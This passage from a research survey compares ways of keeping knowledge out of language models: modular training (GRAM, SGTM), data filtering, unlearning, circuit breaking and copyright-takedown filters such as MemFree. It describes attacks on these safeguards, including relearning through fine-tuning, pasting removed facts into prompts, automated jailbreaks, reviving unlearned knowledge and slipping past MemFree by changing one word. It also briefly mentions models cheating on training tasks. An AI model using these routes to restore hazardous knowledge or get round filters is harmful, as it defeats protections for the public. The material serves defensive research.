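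In principle, one SGTM training run also gives the developer two models, a complete one for trusted users and one with the subject deleted for everyone else. With the main experiment's settings, however, the complete model was also poor at biology, with a penalty of 85%. Looser settings reduced this to 30%, but they also reduced the penalty after deletion from 99% to 88%.

### GRAM: one module for each subject

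GRAM is designed for cases where different users should get different subjects. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, a project of AE Studio with Anthropic, add a small group of neurons per subject to every layer. These neurons make up the subject's module. The large group of neurons already in the layer, the core, is always active. The output of this part of the layer is

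output = core + m₁ × module₁ + m₂ × module₂ + …

where each m is a switch set to 1 or 0. Four modules have four switches and so 2⁴, or sixteen, configurations. A vetted biosecurity laboratory could get the version with virology switched on, while the public gets the one with all four modules off.

During training on virology text, the core and the virology module predict together. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version, in which the core is frozen and only the module learns. In the tests on real subjects, the core was frozen only half the time. On general text, the core learns as usual, and one time in five the training program also switches on a random module so that the core works well with or without it.

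Choosing how often to freeze the general weights involves a trade-off between clean removal and general performance. Roland and colleagues tested this in a model trained on children's stories, with settings ranging from never freezing the weights to freezing them for all text on the special topics. Freezing them for all such text gave the cleanest removal but made the model worse at everything it was supposed to keep. General performance was best when the weights were never frozen, but most of the unwanted knowledge then survived the deletion.

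### The compute ratio, and the test on children's stories

Roland and colleagues report their results as a compute ratio. They train an ordinary model, the baseline, on all the data and record its loss throughout. For any other model they then calculate

compute ratio = baseline training steps needed to reach the model's loss ÷ baseline training steps in total

If the baseline trains for 10,000 steps and reaches the other model's virology loss at step 5,000, the ratio is 0.5. A perfect result would be a ratio of at least 1 on everything the model should keep and 0 on everything removed. These ratios can't be compared with SGTM's penalties, which Shilov and colleagues calculated from a series of models of different sizes.

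The first test used two million computer-written children's stories, each on one of 48 topics. Four topics got modules, and the other 44 formed the general data. For comparison, the researchers trained five separate models on filtered data. They also tested LoRA, here a set of small add-ons trained on top of a filtered model, and MaxEnt, an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on the unwanted text as uncertain as possible. The last column gives the result after brief further training on stories about the removed topics.

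| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

One GRAM model closely matched five filtered models. MaxEnt removed less, and retraining restored nearly all of what it had removed. With a topic deleted, GRAM still predicted stories about it as well as the baseline did about three quarters (0.77) of the way through training. Filtering did no better, because predicting a children's story about aliens takes mostly the same knowledge as predicting any other children's story.

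The sample stories show more clearly what was lost. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. The model has him find a small, glowing alien outside when the alien module is on, and tiny robots working in the fields when it is off, with no noticeable gap in the story.

### Four technical subjects

In the second test, which was closer to the intended use, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialist code. GRAM and LoRA both gave results close to those of data filtering on general text and on both the kept and removed subjects. Filtering needed five training runs to produce its five models, while GRAM used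 no more computation than one ordinary run. GRAM's four modules make the model about a quarter larger, although a version with one subject switched on uses only one of them.

In the relearning test, the researchers trained each model on 512 passages per subject, about half a million tokens, which represents an attacker with little material. GRAM's removal held up about as well as filtering's, while the training mostly undid MaxEnt's. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more material would partly recover the subject, even from a model that never trained on it.

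GRAM did better than LoRA when several subjects were on at once. With all four modules active, GRAM was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained with all four active. LoRA got worse in every subject when the researchers combined its add-ons. Steering a model away from violence and drugs together is difficult because one change can alter the effect of the other, whereas GRAM can switch off two subjects by leaving out two modules. When the researchers increased the number of modules from four to twenty in the story test, the model kept its general ability, but removal became slightly less complete.

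A module can be partly on. When Roland and colleagues multiplied the virology module's output by a number between 0 and 1, performance on virology rose steadily as that number increased, while general performance stayed the same.

They then trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Larger models fell further behind their own baselines on removed subjects and recovered less when retrained. The likely reason is that a small model mostly learns general patterns of language, which help with any subject, while a larger one also learns specialised facts, which it can't learn from other subjects. This is encouraging, but Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. The two largest sizes also had only one training run each.

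### Missing labels

In most of these experiments, every document had a correct label. To test the effect of missing labels, Roland and colleagues removed half of them and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general. GRAM trained on it with all modules active and allowed every weight to change, so that absorption could occur.

With all four subjects removed, GRAM's compute ratio on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. Filtering is the standard that the other methods try to match when labels are complete, but large collections of web text rarely come with good labels, so outperforming filtering here is the strongest argument for GRAM.

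However, the researchers removed the labels at random, whereas a real classifier makes systematic mistakes. It might recognise drug recipes in scientific papers but miss nearly all of those written in slang. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. Work on a different problem provides some encouraging evidence. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used gradient routing to stop models from cheating on their training tasks, and it also suppressed kinds of cheating that their detector always missed.

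### What the tests leave open

GRAM's main results all measure how well a model predicts the next token. Better prediction usually goes with better performance on practical tasks, but the researchers did not ask these models to plan an experiment or answer a dangerous question. They also did not train the models to follow instructions, and they don't know whether doing so would strengthen or weaken the separation between modules. Anthropic says it has not used GRAM in any production model and may never do so.

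Performance may be one reason. A commenter on the forum post about gradient routing argued that leading laboratories would choose a method based on how much it reduces a model's general ability, which favours filtering. Roland and colleagues add that GRAM would make a production system more complicated.

A more basic limit is that the ability being removed may depend on the same facts as a useful one, in which case no choice of weights will separate them. Cloud and colleagues note, for example, that general biology includes much of what someone would need to build a biological weapon.

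A user can also restore the missing material by pasting it into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to be vulnerable to this. A reply to Roland and colleagues' LessWrong post suggests that the developer could monitor prompts for such material, which is a task for an output filter.

The tests of GRAM and SGTM did not measure copying. Related designs such as Memorization Sinks and FlexOlmo address copying by keeping protected text in removable parts.

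SGTM and GRAM also have to be in place from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces REX, which avoids this requirement by moving knowledge within a finished model. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts and a router that picks a few of them for each token. REX copies the experts that hazardous text uses more than general text does, weakens the originals, and continues training so that hazardous text updates only the copies. The developer then deletes the copies and applies RMU lightly to clean up the hazardous knowledge that remains.

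Jin and colleagues tested the result with hazardous biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test that is closer to practical ability than next-token loss. They then gave the models standard further training on 250 million tokens. In one model, Qwen3.5, this training raised accuracy from 32.4% to 42.8% when REX had been applied, and from 44.1% to 78.3% when RMU alone had been applied. The original model scored 83.2%. This suggests that the separation can survive ordinary training after release, though the training was not a deliberate attempt to restore the knowledge.

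### Analysis: could violence or drugs have a module?

No published test of SGTM or GRAM covers drugs or violence as such, so the only evidence is indirect and comes from tests on other subjects. The closest is a second Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues, which removed the category "Military and Warfare". SGTM again removed more of the subject than filtering did when both kept the same amount of other knowledge. But the category includes battles, regiments and warships, and few developers would want a model that knows nothing about them. The experiment shows that SGTM can remove a large humanities subject, but it doesn't show whether SGTM can remove dangerous information about violence while keeping the history.

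Drugs again look like the easier case, since recipes are technical, but choosing the labels is hard. Suppose the training data contains recipes from illegal laboratories, pharmacology textbooks, leaflets about overdoses and novels about addiction. If the developer sends all of these to the drug module, the public version of the model will know little about overdoses. If only the recipes go there, the general weights will learn the drugs' effects and doses from the leaflets and the underlying chemistry from the textbooks, and a capable model might work out a recipe from that.

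Absorption makes the choice harder because it catches unlabelled recipes but could also draw unlabelled medical text into the module, as the entry for "California" drew in "Texas". To prevent this, the developer would have to label the leaflets confidently as ordinary, so that the general weights learn them without the module's help. Labelling the harmless text that resembles drug recipes would therefore matter about as much as labelling the recipes. Leaving most of the text on neighbouring subjects unlabelled can weaken the model on those subjects, as in the Wikipedia experiment, where the penalty on medicine, chemistry and the environment was 38%.

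Violence is a larger problem. Each of GRAM's subjects made up about 0.25% of the text, and a label that covered every violent passage would include far more. The general weights would learn less from all those passages, so the model could lose much of what it knows about how stories and political events unfold. In sample sentences, deleting GRAM's modules mainly made technical words such as "fission" harder to predict. Few words are specific to violence, since "knife", "burn" and "shot" are also used in cooking, medicine and photography.

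A narrower module, for instructions on attacking people, would avoid most of this damage but would also remove less. A module might hold the specialised knowledge needed to build a bomb, but stabbing someone requires none, and a model that knows what knives and bodies are could describe it without having trained on any instructions.

The story test suggests a more promising use. One of its four topics was "A Deadline or Time Limit", a plot device rather than a field of knowledge. With that topic's module on, a boy preparing fireworks watches the clock tick down. Turning the module off removes the time pressure. The maker of a children's storytelling app might remove violence in the same way. It would need reliably labeled training stories, and it would have to accept that violence would become less likely but still possible. With the deadline module off, GRAM still had a compute ratio of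 0.61 on deadline stories.

Even with a well-made module, access to the subject depends on which version of the model people can use, whatever their purpose. A hospital could have the drug module on, but someone trying to help a friend after an overdose would be using the public version, with the module off. As with steering, switching the module on for particular requests would require a classifier.

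The developer also has to decide what each subject covers before an expensive training run. If the public version gives bad advice about overdoses because too much medical text went into the drug module, the developer can either switch the module back on for everyone or change the labels and retrain, which costs far more than updating an output filter.

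## Deep Ignorance: leaving material out of training, compared with removing it afterwards

GRAM and SGTM are both meant to match data filtering, a simpler built-in control. Filtering isn't architectural, because it reserves no part of the model for the missing subject. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested it on models with 6.9 billion parameters, about 27 times the size of SGTM's Wikipedia model. The team, mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, wanted a safeguard for models with public weights, where an output filter is no help. They filtered out biology that might help someone build a weapon, and did not test violence, drugs or copyrighted text.

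### A filter in two stages

The first stage of filtering is a blocklist. A language model picked out scientific terms from 15,231 papers on dangerous biology, then confirmed that each term was relevant to biological risk. The final list has 6,178 terms. A document with fewer than two of them stays in the training data. This step clears about 92% of web documents with very little computation.

The second stage is a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled documents. It scores each flagged document in chunks, and the document is removed if any chunk scores above 0.0105 on a scale from 0 to 1, so even a low score is enough. Building and running the two stages added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

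On test documents from the WMDP collections, the blocklist had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Adding web documents lowered the precision to 44%. The blocklist therefore misses very little, but more than half of what it flags may be harmless. Its terms include "coronaviruses", "inactivated vaccine" and "microcephaly", so an ordinary article about vaccination could easily contain two.

O'Brien and colleagues concentrated on two versions of the filter. The strong filter uses the blocklist alone and deletes everything it flags, which was 8.42% of documents in the main training run and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter adds the classifier in the final stage, which cuts deletions there to 4.96%. The team also trained a model on data filtered with the classifier in both stages, at a threshold of 0.5. This filter removed only 0.94% of documents from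 the main run, about a ninth of what the blocklist removed, so most of what the strong filter deleted was probably harmless.

Developers filtering out drug content would face the same choice. A blocklist of opioid names and reagents would flag nearly every recipe, but it would also flag most leaflets about overdoses.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained each model on 550 billion tokens, replacing the deleted documents with other text. They tested the models' knowledge with the four-option biology questions from WMDP. Many of these questions are easy to guess. Choosing the longest answer gets 46% right, and three language models all chose the correct answer to 405 of them without seeing the question, so the researchers dropped those 405. In a second test, they calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the four options together, and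 counted the most probable answer as its choice.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Random guessing would score about 25% on the biology tests. The last column averages MMLU and three tests of reading and common sense.

| Filter | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, answers scored separately | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
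| Weak | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

The filtered models did no better than chance when answers were scored separately, but they stayed above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because a model can learn general tricks for comparing options. The strong filter reduced general ability only slightly. The weak filter seems to have improved it, but nearly all of that gain comes from one test, which asks for the last word of a passage, so the improvement may be noise.

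The unfiltered model didn't know much of this biology either. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only until it passed 50% on the full set of questions, and they did not train any of the models to act as chatbots. The results show that filtering can keep a modest amount of specialist knowledge out of a model of limited ability. A much stronger model might work out more of the missing facts from the chemistry and medicine that remain in its training data.

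### Training the facts back in, or pasting them into the prompt

In the relearning test, the researchers trained the models further on the 24,453 dangerous papers, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards added after training had failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training, and training on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore any biology knowledge.

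O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is very many. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They expect finding good training text to be harder, since WMDP's data and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. Such text would be much easier to find for a drug whose recipe circulates on forums, though someone who already has the recipe gains little by teaching it to a model.

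Supplying the missing facts in the prompt is much easier. Deep Ignorance tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to use a text that contains them, so a chatbot with web search could find the missing material and explain it.

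This weakness can be useful to a company that runs its own model. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the company could give trusted users access to a database of the material left out of training. The database could serve the same purpose as a GRAM module, without anyone having to plan a module in advance.

### Facts and tendencies

Filtering worked well for biology but much less well for toxic text. Maini and colleagues trained models on data filtered for toxic and otherwise harmful content, and found that they were sometimes less resistant to attacks than models trained on unfiltered data, even after safety training. When O'Brien and colleagues ran their own attacks on the filtered models, they found that filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to further training, and that prompts with several examples of harmful answers still worked.

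O'Brien and colleagues think the difference depends on what the filter is meant to prevent. Scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents can't easily replace it. Tendencies such as toxicity or willingness to go along with harmful requests don't require precise knowledge. For example, a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words and a basic understanding of what hurts people.

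*Deep Ignorance* presents this as speculation, and the studies behind it differ in subject, model size, data and attacks. The idea is still plausible, and it gives a useful way to divide material on violence and drugs. Filtering the training data might keep a model from learning the exact facts needed to make a synthetic opioid or a reliable explosive. A developer would need refusal training, steering or an output filter to stop text that doesn't depend on such facts, such as a threat against a neighbour, a gloating description of a beating or a cheerful suggestion to try heroin.

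### Toxic text that makes toxicity easier to steer away

*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) reports that removing toxic text from the training data made models write less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. Filtering for general quality also made models worse at recognising toxic text and, surprisingly, made their writing more toxic.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that a developer may do better to leave some toxic text in and suppress toxicity afterwards. A model has more concepts to represent than its hidden states have entries, so the directions of different concepts must overlap. The paper measures a concept's entanglement by its largest overlap with any other concept:

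entanglement of concept i = the largest |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j

Here each v is a unit vector. If toxicity is rare in the training text, its direction may lie close to that of something common and harmless, so steering away from toxicity also disturbs the harmless concept. In a tiny model trained on artificial sequences, a concept became less entangled with others as the researchers added more examples of it.

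They then trained models with about a billion parameters on clean web text plus varying amounts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive posts. The best mixture was about 10% 4chan. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary text. A higher loss means more damage to general ability.

| Training data | Steering | ToxiGen | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
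|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it is less toxic than the clean model with the same steering, at almost the same loss. Medium steering damages the 4chan model about as much as strong steering damages the clean one. At those strengths, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen, which concerns minority groups, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts.

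Preference alignment also worked better on the 4chan model, lowering its ToxiGen score to 27.5, compared with 38.9 for the clean model. Li and colleagues then attacked both models with automatically generated prompts. With strong steering, the attacks succeeded 38.5% of the time on the 4chan model and 46% on the clean one. Without steering, they succeeded at least 80% of the time on both, so clean data alone gave little protection.

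This result is a reason to prefer steering over filtering for violent or abusive language, at least when a company runs the model itself. If the weights are public, anyone can leave the steering off and get a model more toxic than one trained on filtered data. The result doesn't support keeping drug recipes in the training data, because Li and colleagues measured offensive language, not dangerous facts.

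### Reading high-risk text without learning to write it

A developer can also keep the toxic text but change what the model learns from it. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, call their method SLUNG. A classifier first labels each token of the training text as low-risk or high-risk. If p is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, then

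loss for a low-risk token = −log p

loss for a high-risk token = 0 (masked version) or −log(1 − p) (unlikelihood version)

Suppose the next word is a slur and the model gives it a probability of 0.2. Ordinary training assigns a loss of 1.61 and makes the slur more probable. The masked version assigns no loss, so the model isn't trained to write the word. The unlikelihood version assigns a loss of 0.22 and makes the slur less probable. If the slur's probability were 0.9, that loss would be 2.30.

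In both versions the slur stays in the model's input. If the post continues "and the moderators banned him", the model has to predict "banned" from context that includes the slur, so training rewards it for learning what kind of word gets people banned.

Wang and colleagues tested this in the last part of a billion-parameter model's training, with 212 million tokens from toxic Reddit documents. Both versions produced models that wrote much less toxic text than a model trained normally on the same documents, and their hidden states separated toxic from harmless comments better. The unlikelihood version made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit posts, probably because it also penalised some of the forum's everyday style.

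In a second experiment, a stand-in for copyright, the researchers trained the model on facts about invented authors and labelled only the authors' names as high-risk.

| Training | Answers containing a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None on these authors | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Unlikelihood | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model's high figure comes from copying names out of the questions. The SLUNG models gave about three quarters as many fully correct answers as the model with ordinary training, and they usually avoided the name, for example by writing "he" or "she". That is impressive control over particular words, which steering vectors did badly at, but it falls far short of protecting a book. In one sample answer, the unlikelihood model avoids the author's name but repeats fourteen consecutive words of its training text.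 The method still worked as intended, because those words were labelled low-risk.

To protect a novel, the developer would have to label all of it high-risk. The model would then learn about the book only from harmless text placed after it, such as a review or a summary. Wang and colleagues did not try this, and they leave resistance to jailbreaks for future work. Jailbreak resistance matters for drug recipes because a model that can discuss a recipe competently may contain the facts needed to write it.

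### Unlearning and circuit breaking

Filtering and SLUNG both have to happen during training, whereas unlearning starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. The simplest method, gradient ascent, adjusts the model's weights to raise the loss on the text to forget, the reverse of ordinary training, while training on the text to retain limits the damage. RMU instead disrupts the model's hidden states, and MaxEnt disrupts its predictions. In the tests of SGTM and GRAM, further training quickly undid both. Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suggest that erased knowledge returns so easily partly because the usual methods overlook the embedding layer, which turns each token into its first list of numbers.

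Circuit breaking, the main alternative to filtering in *Deep Ignorance*, adds small sets of extra weights at several layers. These are trained to leave the hidden states unchanged on harmless text, but on harmful text to turn each hidden state at right angles to its original direction, so that the dot product of the two is zero. If a hidden state had only two numbers, (3, 4) might become (4, −3), since 3 × 4 + 4 × (−3) = 0. The later layers then receive nothing along the direction they normally use. O'Brien and colleagues also tried a version with latent adversarial training, in which a program alters the hidden states to provoke harmful answers while the model is trained to resist.

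Circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice biology questions and slightly worse when the program scored each answer separately. The two methods had different weaknesses. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid circuit breaking, so a company could remove the safeguard by accident when training such a model on its own documents. But circuit breaking kept the model from using a biology abstract in its prompt, which filtering could not do.

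The team therefore applied circuit breaking to the filtered models. The combination was more resistant than filtering alone to prompts with sample questions and answers and to edits to the model's hidden states. It still failed when an attacker both trained the model on biology papers and put the relevant abstract in the prompt. If the same protection were applied to drug information, it might prevent a doctor from getting a summary of a toxicology report, because the model would struggle with the text no matter who supplied it.

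O'Brien and colleagues also tried to teach the models false biology by adding rewritten papers to the last stage of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised scores on the biology questions, perhaps because even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject.

### Knowledge that unlearning leaves behind

In their November 2026 study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap examined publicly available models that other researchers had made to unlearn cybersecurity. Some scored close to chance when choosing among answers A to D. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the researchers then removed the letters and compared the probabilities of the answers themselves. Of 23 unlearned models, 14 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

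The report describes two ways the knowledge stays hidden. In some models, text about cybersecurity acts as a trigger that disrupts the later computation. The methods that looked most successful on the ordinary test worked this way. With two of them, K-FADE and CUT, unlearning had shifted the hidden states in one direction, and removing that shift raised the share of right answers ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. In other models, including those made with gradient ascent, the answer seems to form in the middle layers and then disappear near the end, where a group of neurons has become at least 3 times, and sometimes more than 50 times, as active as before. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons restored some of the right answers.

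In a 2024 experiment described by 凤凰网, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the forgotten facts, then asked about others that the models couldn't have inferred from them. Accuracy on those returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. In December 2026, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* reported that researchers from Microsoft and UMass had recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests.

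*Deep Ignorance* reports a similar test, in which the program scored each biology answer separately and the models trained on filtered data performed at chance. The subjects and models differ, but we would expect this result if the facts were missing and not just hidden. Hidden knowledge may be acceptable in a chatbot whose owner controls the weights and screens the answers, but it is a serious weakness in a model that anyone can download and retrain.

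If a developer discovers unwanted material after training, filtering it out of the training data means training the model again from scratch. Each full run by O'Brien and colleagues took about five days on 128 processors, and a leading company's run takes far longer. A rights holder who finds their novel in a finished model's training data will usually have to settle for unlearning or an output filter.

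## Blocklists, prompts and unlearning tested as copyright safeguards

In *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2024) compared unlearning with filters and instructions as ways to stop a finished model from reproducing particular texts. They call this a copyright takedown, after the notices that rights holders send to US websites. Their benchmark, CoTaEval, was the first to measure how well such takedowns work and what else the model loses.

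CoTaEval is now dated. Its main models are from Meta's Llama 2 family, released in 2023, and newer methods have outscored the ones it compared. Researchers still use those older methods as baselines. For example, *Anchored Decoding* (2026) compares MemFree with decoding that uses two models.

### What CoTaEval measures

The protected texts are 1,000 CNN articles and 500 passages from books. Wei and colleagues chose texts that a Llama 2 model could predict easily, because models are most likely to copy these at length. The results therefore reflect a hard case rather than everyday use.

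CoTaEval tests whether a model copies text from its weights and from its prompt. To test the first, the researchers trained Llama 2 7B further on the news articles, then gave it the opening of an article to continue. To test the second, they put the whole article in the prompt, as a chatbot with web search might. Unlearning doesn't help in the second case, because the text doesn't come from the weights.

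Eight measures compare the model's continuation with the original:

- the longest unbroken run of shared text, counted once in characters and once in words
- the total length of all shared runs of more than three words
- two ROUGE scores, which give the share of the original's words that reappear, in any order or in the same order
- the number of single-character changes that would turn one text into the other
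- the proportion of three-word sequences that the texts have in common
- similarity of meaning, as judged by a separate model

The researchers combine these measures into a win rate, which is how often a method copies less than a randomly chosen competitor on a random example and measure. A win rate doesn't show how many words the model copied. It also depends on the competitors, so win rates from different tables aren't comparable. The same method on the same news articles scored 45.7% in one of CoTaEval's comparisons and 63.0% in another.

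Copyright does not protect facts, so CoTaEval also tests whether the model can still use facts from the blocked texts. The model answers questions about the blocked articles and summarises the blocked book passages, then does the same for unblocked texts. CoTaEval measures general ability with MMLU and with MT-Bench, a set of conversations that a language model scores out of 10. It also measures speed in tokens per second.

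### Asking the model not to copy

The easiest method is to put an instruction in the system prompt. Wei and colleagues tried six wordings, three of them from real products. The best came from Microsoft's Bing Chat and forbade answers that infringe the copyright in books, news articles or song lyrics. Another, from the DBRX model, told the model that it had never trained on copyrighted books.

An instruction seems to work mainly by making the model refuse. The model copied 123 consecutive words of an article about a baseball player's death when it had no instruction, and declined to continue the article when it had one. It copied 154 consecutive words of an article about a couple accused of spying for Cuba with or without the instruction. Wei and colleagues suggest that a model has to refuse within the first few tokens, and that it will probably keep copying once it has started.

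The effect also varied between models. With the news article in the prompt, the instruction raised the win rate from 25.4% to 59.1% for Llama 2 7B, but only from 15.9% to 28.4% for the 70B version. For Gemma 2 9B, which was not trained with system prompts, it rose from 16.4% to 18.7%.

### MemFree and the Bloom filter

MemFree is a blocklist applied while the model generates text. In *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) designed it to test how much protection a perfect filter for exact copies would give. The developer stores every sequence of n tokens from the protected texts. Before adding a token to the output, the program checks whether it would complete a stored sequence. If so, the program tries the next most probable token instead.

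Suppose a protected novel contains the sentence "The lighthouse keeper counted nine ships before the storm". If n = 5 and we count whole words instead of tokens, the blocklist holds five sequences from that sentence. The model has written "The lighthouse keeper counted" and is about to copy the rest.

| Proposed word | Last five words | On the blocklist? |
|---|---|---|
| nine | The lighthouse keeper counted nine | Yes, rejected |
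| 9 | The lighthouse keeper counted 9 | No |
| ships | lighthouse keeper counted 9 ships | No |
| before | keeper counted 9 ships before | No |
| the | counted 9 ships before the | No |
| storm | 9 ships before the storm | No |

Writing "9" for "nine" lets the other eight words through, because every later sequence contains the changed word. The longest shared run falls from nine words to four, but the total length of shared runs falls only from nine to eight. In a longer passage, changing one word in every n is enough, so the model can copy 80% of the words when n is 5 and 90% when n is 10.

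If the model's second choice had been "ten", the filter would have made the sentence false. MemFree introduced errors like this in CoTaEval's examples. In one, it changed the 2008 hurricane season to the "200" season and misspelled several words. In another, about a company's spending, it changed $12,000 to "$12,00".

Blocking longer sequences does less harm to the model's factual knowledge but allows more copying. With six-token sequences, Llama 2 7B's score on facts from the blocked articles fell from 53.9 to 47.3. With 24-token sequences, the score stayed at 53.9, but the win rate fell from 63.0% to 43.0%.

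A program can't search terabytes of text before every token, so MemFree uses a Bloom filter, a compact record of which sequences are on the list. The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at first. To store a sequence, the program runs it through several hash functions, each of which gives a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a sequence, the program looks up the bits at its positions. If any bit is 0, the sequence isn't on the list. If all are 1, it probably is, although other sequences may have set the same bits.

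A Bloom filter therefore never misses a stored sequence, but it sometimes gives a false alarm. For m bits, s stored sequences and k hash functions, the chance of one is about

(1 − e^(−ks/m))^k

A Bloom filter with ten bits per sequence and seven hash functions wrongly rejects about 0.8% of tokens, or roughly four in a 500-token answer. A larger filter makes fewer errors.

Ippolito and colleagues built a 1.6-gigabyte blocklist for an 800-gigabyte training collection by storing only the ten-token sequences that the collection repeats, since models memorize repeated text most readily. Storing every ten-token sequence would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. The smaller blocklist would not protect a novel that appears only once in the collection.

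### Contrasting scores with and without the protected passage

Reversed context-aware decoding, or R-CAD, also changes the choice of the next token. The program searches a collection of protected texts for the passage closest to the prompt. It then runs the model twice, with and without that passage in the prompt, and combines the logits:

new logit = (1 + α) × logit without the passage − α × logit with the passage

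Here α sets the strength. Suppose α is 1 and "nine" has a logit of 3.0 without the lighthouse passage and 6.0 with it. Its new logit is 2 × 3.0 − 6.0 = 0. If "several" has a logit of 2.5 without the passage and 1.5 with it, its new logit is 2 × 2.5 − 1.5 = 3.5, so the model writes "several ships".

The passage also raises the scores of correct facts, and the subtraction then lowers them. R-CAD seems to do no harm to factual answers in CoTaEval's main results because it runs only when the search finds a close enough match, and the test questions did not trigger it. When Wei and colleagues supplied the right article for every question, the score on facts fell from 40.5 to 5.7.

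### Unlearning compared with the other methods

CoTaEval tests gradient ascent and three other kinds of unlearning. Gradient difference combines gradient ascent with normal training on text the model should keep. KL minimization instead keeps the model's predictions on that text close to the original model's. Preference optimization trains the model to answer "I don't know" when asked about the blocked text.

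The table gives the results for articles in Llama 2 7B's weights. Higher is better in every column.

| Method | Win rate | Facts, blocked articles | Facts, other articles | MMLU | MT-Bench | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 1.00 |
| System prompt | 54.1% | 33.4 | 33.0 | 34.0 | 4.4 | 1.00 |
| MemFree | 24.8% | 36.2 | 37.9 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.94 |
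| R-CAD | 41.7% | 40.5 | 40.6 | 35.3 | 4.7 | 0.53 |
| Gradient ascent | 30.3% | 26.9 | 25.8 | 27.9 | 3.3 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | 64.1% | 16.9 | 16.2 | 15.8 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| KL minimization | 61.4% | 16.9 | 15.9 | 17.6 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| Preference optimization | 66.2% | 28.3 | 24.7 | 33.1 | 2.4 | 1.00 |

No method did well on every measure. Unlearning methods had the three highest win rates, but they made the models less capable. Preference optimization lowered the model's score on facts from the blocked articles by 30% and its MT-Bench score by nearly half. After gradient difference or KL minimization, the model scored below random guessing on MMLU, so it may have copied less partly because it could no longer write a sensible answer. Unlearning also damaged the model's knowledge of articles that were not blocked.

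These figures may not apply to an undamaged model, because the extra training on news had already lowered Llama 2 7B's MMLU score from 48.2 to 35.3 before any takedown. Unlearning is also sensitive to its settings, and Wei and colleagues needed about 30 hours of processor time per method to find good ones.

MemFree did better when the article was in the prompt. For Llama 2 70B, it raised the win rate from 15.9% to 62.8%, but the score on facts from the blocked articles fell from 59.5 to 51.4.

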